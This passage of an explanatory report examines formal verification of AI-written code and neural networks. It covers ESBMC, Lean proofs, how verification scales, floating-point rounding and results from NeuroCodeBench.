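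Dantas and colleagues say their group was the first to deploy this kind of system on a real industrial codebase. As evidence, they cite a change Cordeiro made to NVIDIA's OpenSMA code in late April 2026, three to four weeks before *Agentic Model Checking* appeared online. The title of the change, "Add ESBMC verification harnesses for OpenSMA", shows that he added ESBMC checks, but not what part an agent played. The date a paper appears is also weak evidence of when its authors built their system.

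The survey treats that paper as parallel work by outsiders, yet the paper's current version lists Cordeiro as a co-author. The broader idea is older. Lemur, a system that Wu, Barrett and Narodytska introduced in 2023, had a language model propose intermediate steps for a verifier. According to the survey, Lemur solved 107 competition tasks, while ESBMC alone solved 68.

### Variation between runs

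A language model can give a correct repair on one run and a subtly wrong one on the next, even with the same prompt and settings. Dantas and colleagues call this a "structural obstacle" in safety-critical work, where regulators require reproducible results. Developers can take several samples and have ESBMC reject the bad ones, but according to the survey, this adds delay without fully solving the problem.

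VerIbmc's overall score is fairly stable across runs, although a particular program may succeed on one run and fail on another. Its totals over three runs with GPT-OSS-120B were 428, 431 and 428, and the published headline figure is the highest of these. With Llama-3.1-8B, the totals ranged from 332 to 342.

This variation matters less if the developer saves the model's output, because ESBMC can recheck a saved repair or invariant without the model. An auditor could then treat the model as a development aid and concentrate on the checker. Rechecking does not help if the specification leaves something out, because every check would omit the same thing.

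The checker would then need its own approval. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a supplement on development tools, and Dantas and colleagues say that frequent changes to ESBMC make the supplement's requirements hard to meet. They propose freezing one version for certified projects and continuing research on another. They suggest that a company such as VeriBee, which Cordeiro co-founded, could maintain the frozen version.

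### The alternative of machine-checked proofs

Leo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean and co-wrote Z3, one of ESBMC's solvers, argues for full machine-checked proofs that software meets its specification. In Lean, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This follows the same principle as Cordeiro's approach, but the check is stricter. A Lean proof can cover executions of any length and rich properties, such as that a sorting program returns the same items in the right order. It also requires trusting much less code than ESBMC and its solvers do.

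Dantas and colleagues present ESBMC as filling a gap between simple code checkers and "heavyweight theorem provers". The usual objection to theorem provers, the labour they require, is weaker now that AI models write Lean proofs at scale, because a team may no longer need a specialist for every proof.

ESBMC keeps some practical advantages. It works directly on existing C code and looks for standard faults without a written specification, whereas a Lean proof about a C program first needs a precise model of what that program does. ESBMC also produces a counterexample when a check fails. Sun and colleagues note that proof-based methods with language models give stronger guarantees but typically don't produce counterexamples, which makes them less useful for finding and repairing faults.

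A team could use ESBMC to find faults during development and save full proofs for the most critical parts. The published materials for *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* already include both Lean proofs and ESBMC case studies. Both methods still need a complete specification. If the requirement about the open lid is missing, Lean will accept a proof about the full tank, just as ESBMC does.

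## What limits of scale does he see, for programs and for neural networks?

The formula that ESBMC builds from a program can become too large or too hard for any solver. Dantas and colleagues call this a "fundamental challenge" for large codebases and attribute it to the complexity of the program, the loop bounds and the number of threads. Neural networks are harder still, and software verifiers such as ESBMC have so far handled only very small ones.

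### How the work grows in ordinary programs

Nested loops multiply the copies that unrolling produces. If a loop of 100 repetitions contains another of 100, unrolling produces 10,000 copies of the inner body.

Each independent `if` statement doubles the number of routes through a program, so thirty in a row allow 2³⁰ routes, or about 1.07 billion. ESBMC keeps the formula much smaller by merging the two branches after each `if`, but the solver may still have to try a great many combinations before it can rule out an error.

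Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time and may share memory. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a third thread of the same length raises the total to about 5.6 trillion. To reduce this number, ESBMC limits how often the program may switch between threads. With at most two switches, the two threads have only 20 possible orders. ESBMC can then miss a fault that needs three switches, although Dantas and colleagues say that most data races and deadlocks need only a few. ESBMC also skips orders that cannot affect the result, such as those that differ only in steps that use separate memory.

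### Remedies for programs

Suppose ESBMC raises the bound from 1 to 100 one step at a time. If it rebuilds the formula at every step, it processes 5,050 copies of the loop body in total. Incremental solving keeps the old formula and what the solver has derived from it, so ESBMC adds only 100 copies. Dantas and colleagues report speed-ups of more than three times on programs that need deep unrolling. But memory use grows with depth and can become prohibitive beyond a depth of about 500.

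Contracts make each problem smaller because ESBMC can use a function's contract in place of its body wherever the program calls the function. The survey suggests having language models propose contracts, as ConVer does. It also suggests importing loop summaries from other analysis tools and predicting which solver will be fastest on a given formula.

A faster solver only delays the problem, because each extra branch can double the work. Contracts help more because each formula then covers roughly one function, regardless of the program's size.

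Language models may also make full proofs practical for larger amounts of code. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of nearly 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The project worked on compiled code, and the proofs don't cover everything the libraries are supposed to do.

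### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, often called neurons. A typical property says that small changes to an input must not change the network's answer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, a paper that Cordeiro co-wrote, define it in essentially this way:

```
for every x':   ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε   implies   argmax f(x') = argmax f(x)
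```

Here `x` is a particular input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values. The network `f` gives each possible label a score, and `argmax` picks the label with the highest score. The property is that every input within distance ε of `x` gets the same label as `x`.

A tiny network with two inputs, `a` and `b`, shows where the difficulty comes from:

```
h1 = max(0, a + b)
h2 = max(0, a − b)
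score of "stop" = 3
score of "go"   = h1 + h2
```

The units `h1` and `h2` are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. When `a` and `b` are both 0, "stop" wins by 3 to 0. Suppose each input may now change by up to 1 in either direction. Each ReLU is either off (output zero) or on, which gives four cases:

| `h1` | `h2` | Score of "go" | Highest possible score |
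|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | a + b | 2 |
| Off | On | a − b | 2 |
| On | On | 2a | 2 |

"Go" never scores more than 2, so "stop" always wins and the property holds. Within each case the network's calculation is linear, but every extra ReLU can double the number of cases. Sixteen ReLUs allow up to 65,536 combinations, and 1,024 allow about 10³⁰⁸.

Verifiers try to avoid examining every case. A quick estimate shows that `h1` and `h2` can each be at most 2, so "go" can score at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it ignores that the two units cannot both reach 2 at once. The verifier can split on `h1` alone. If `h1` is off, "go" scores at most 2 and that half needs no more work. Only the other half needs a further split, so three cases are enough.

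According to Manino and colleagues, the most effective tools combine this kind of search with better estimates. For the most popular kinds of network and property, however, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

### From a million neurons to a language model

Researchers call the property above robustness. Manino and colleagues say the best specialised verifiers can check it for networks of more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. They cite VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, for both figures.

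These figures are hard to compare directly with language models, which people usually measure in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One neuron can have thousands of parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that wrote code for VULBENCH-CPP, has about 70 billion.

Language models differ from image classifiers in more than size. An image classifier runs once and chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a language model runs again for every word or part of a word it writes, so a property of a whole answer covers many runs. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a prompt, since adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. Researchers are extending verification to language models, but a robustness proof for an image network is far from a proof that a chatbot behaves well.

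### The case for better languages

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that faster verifiers would not solve everything. They say researchers have concentrated on efficient algorithms and paid too little attention to the languages that connect a property, a network and the software that runs it. They presented the paper in May 2025 at ESOP, a conference on programming languages. Its eleven authors are listed alphabetically, so Cordeiro's name coming first does not indicate his share of the work.

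Even writing down a property is awkward. The standard format, VNN-LIB, can describe only one network at a time, so users cannot directly state that two networks must give similar answers. A robustness property for small images fits on one line in mathematical notation but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, has a formal definition of what its statements mean, so two tools could interpret the same file differently.

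Some properties are easy to state in ordinary terms. For example, one well-known test network gives aircraft advice on avoiding collisions, and it must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers could write this property as a formula because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. No one has a comparable formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian, so users normally check small regions around known examples.

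Training adds another mismatch, because a verifier checks a logical statement that is either true or false, whereas training gradually reduces a penalty. If the statement is that "stop" outscores "go", the penalty could be the amount by which "go" is ahead. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the training and verification versions of a property can differ, even for robustness. For example, one version may limit how far the scores move while the other requires the label to stay the same. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny movement can change the label. Tools can translate a logical statement into a penalty automatically, but training on that penalty does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the statement.

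The paper also describes an "embedding gap" between real-world quantities and the numbers a network receives. Suppose a network receives 0 when a switch is off and 1 when it is on. If only those two values are allowed, each switch doubles the number of cases to check, and 20 switches give more than a million. Users therefore often allow every value between 0 and 1. The verifier may then report a failure at 0.97, a setting the switch does not have.

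This gap also affects proofs about a whole system, which must show that the network satisfies a numerical property, that satisfying it gives the right result in real-world terms, and that the surrounding program is then safe. Neural network verifiers usually prove only the first. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of the testing library Hypothesis raises a similar concern about the gaps between a property, a specification, an implementation and reality. For instance, a robustness proof cannot show that fog will change a camera's image by less than ε.

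The verifier may also contain errors. If it reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on that input and check. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, so some verifiers produce a proof for a simpler program to check. The verifier Marabou does this, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Other researchers have built a checker that uses exact arithmetic, but it is slower.

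### Two proposed solutions

Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally like a single language for training networks, stating properties and proving them. It would use dependent types, which let a program's types include conditions such as the exact size of an image or the range of an input. The language would reject any program that did not provably meet those conditions. They acknowledge that replacing established tools would be an "uphill battle" and that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult.

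Their more realistic short-term plan is to keep one expressive language for properties and pass parts of the work to existing tools. Each tool would come with a precise description of what it accepts and guarantees, and would ideally produce a proof with its answer. Two prototypes already do some of this. CAISAR can send one specification to several verifiers, and Vehicle can connect a result about a network to a proof about the larger system.

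The paper compares eight existing tools on five needs: precise meaning, the embedding gap, the link to running code, checkable proofs and support for training. No tool meets all five. αβ-CROWN meets none, although it is one of the best performers in VNN-COMP. ESBMC at least partly meets two, precise meaning and the link to running code.

This is a strong argument about whether a proof means what its user thinks it means, but it is much weaker on scale, because a better language does not reduce the number of ReLU combinations.

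### A network as mathematics and as code

Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer usually stores numbers in 32 bits or fewer and rounds after each operation. A property proved for the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

Manino and colleagues illustrate this with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

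```
softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)
```

In exact arithmetic, a larger `x` always gives a larger result. With 32-bit numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.00000286 gives a smaller result, about 0.93749994. The error comes from adding 1. The exact sum is about 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds the sum up to about 16.00000381. Dividing by the rounded sum makes the result too small.

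The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics chips perform many operations in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs and that ONNX files do not record. In their slides for the ESOP talk, Cordeiro and colleagues end a list of such problems with "Access to software implementation is required!"

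An attacker could exploit a verifier that ignores rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who searched for inputs that break a proved property once rounding is taken into account. They also cite Zombori and others, who built networks with backdoors that such a verifier cannot detect. A verifier can also report a counterexample that does not occur in the running program.

Using integers, often 8-bit ones, removes some of these problems because the order of addition does not affect the result if the total stays within range. Integer networks need different verification methods, including the bit-level reasoning that SMT solvers already provide. But converting a network to integers changes it, so the developer must check that it remains accurate.

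### How software verifiers performed on network code

If the implementation matters, one option is to convert the network to C and check it with a tool such as ESBMC. To test this, *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, including Cordeiro, 2023) assembles 32 small networks and 607 properties. The properties cover mathematical functions, individual activation functions such as ReLU, and complete networks. The researchers generated the C code with tools for small devices, because mainstream libraries such as PyTorch mix several languages and are hard to verify.

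The researchers needed to know the right answers in advance. Sixteen of the networks approximate a curve and take only one input, so the researchers could run each one on every 32-bit number in the relevant range. Exhaustive testing gave the right answers for these networks without a verifier, but it quickly becomes impractical with more inputs.

Six leading software verifiers, including ESBMC and CBMC, had 900 seconds to check each property. All six gave many wrong verdicts relative to right ones. Manino and colleagues suggested that one likely reason was incomplete support for C's mathematical library. About half of the undecided results were timeouts on the larger networks.

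In the ESOP paper, Cordeiro and Manino reach the same conclusion about software verifiers. They say that automated testing is currently more effective, although testing cannot prove correctness.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which Manino and colleagues released in 2025, has 912 examples and networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Llama 3.3 70B is about 400,000 times larger than the largest of these networks. The researchers ran eight verifiers with the settings from the 2024 software verification competition. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the examples, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

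The later study also tested the earlier explanation about the mathematical library by giving the verifiers explicit C code for the missing functions. The results barely improved, so missing functions cannot be the main problem. Floating-point arithmetic is a more likely cause, because translating a single 64-bit addition into true-or-false variables takes thousands of clauses, according to Dantas and colleagues. Some solvers handle floating-point numbers more efficiently, but a layer that connects 100 units to 100 others still needs 10,000 multiplications.

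The benchmark has encouraged some progress. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) notes that the benchmark's first version joined the software verification competition in November 2023. Manino and colleagues found that most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, while version 2.0 has had a more moderate effect. They also tested ESBMC releases since 2018 and found that newer ones did not always do better.

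### Checking the output instead of the model

These limits do not prevent ESBMC from checking code that a language model writes, because ESBMC analyses the finished program and not the model.

Checking a model's output means showing that one program never writes outside an array, whatever input it receives. Verifying the model itself would mean showing this for every program it could write in response to any prompt. That would require reasoning about billions of parameters and then about an enormous range of possible programs.

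Checking AI-written code is easier than verifying a neural network, but each result covers only one program, so the next program needs its own check. The check also needs a precise property, which is often missing when a model gives medical advice or decides what an agent should do. If a network directly controls a vehicle, there may be no separate program to check, which leaves the harder task of verifying the network itself. Cordeiro's approach to AI-written code is therefore much closer to practical use than his wider aim of verifying AI systems.

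A third possibility is to verify the ordinary software around a model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build software that runs language models and has machine-checked proofs of its key properties. One concern is keeping customers isolated from one another when their queries share a graphics chip. Keystone's funder, the British research agency ARIA, argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", much as Cordeiro and his co-authors do.

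*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and suggests that coding agents could make it practical for much more infrastructure. Such proofs could show that one customer cannot read another's queries, but they would not show that the model's answers are correct.
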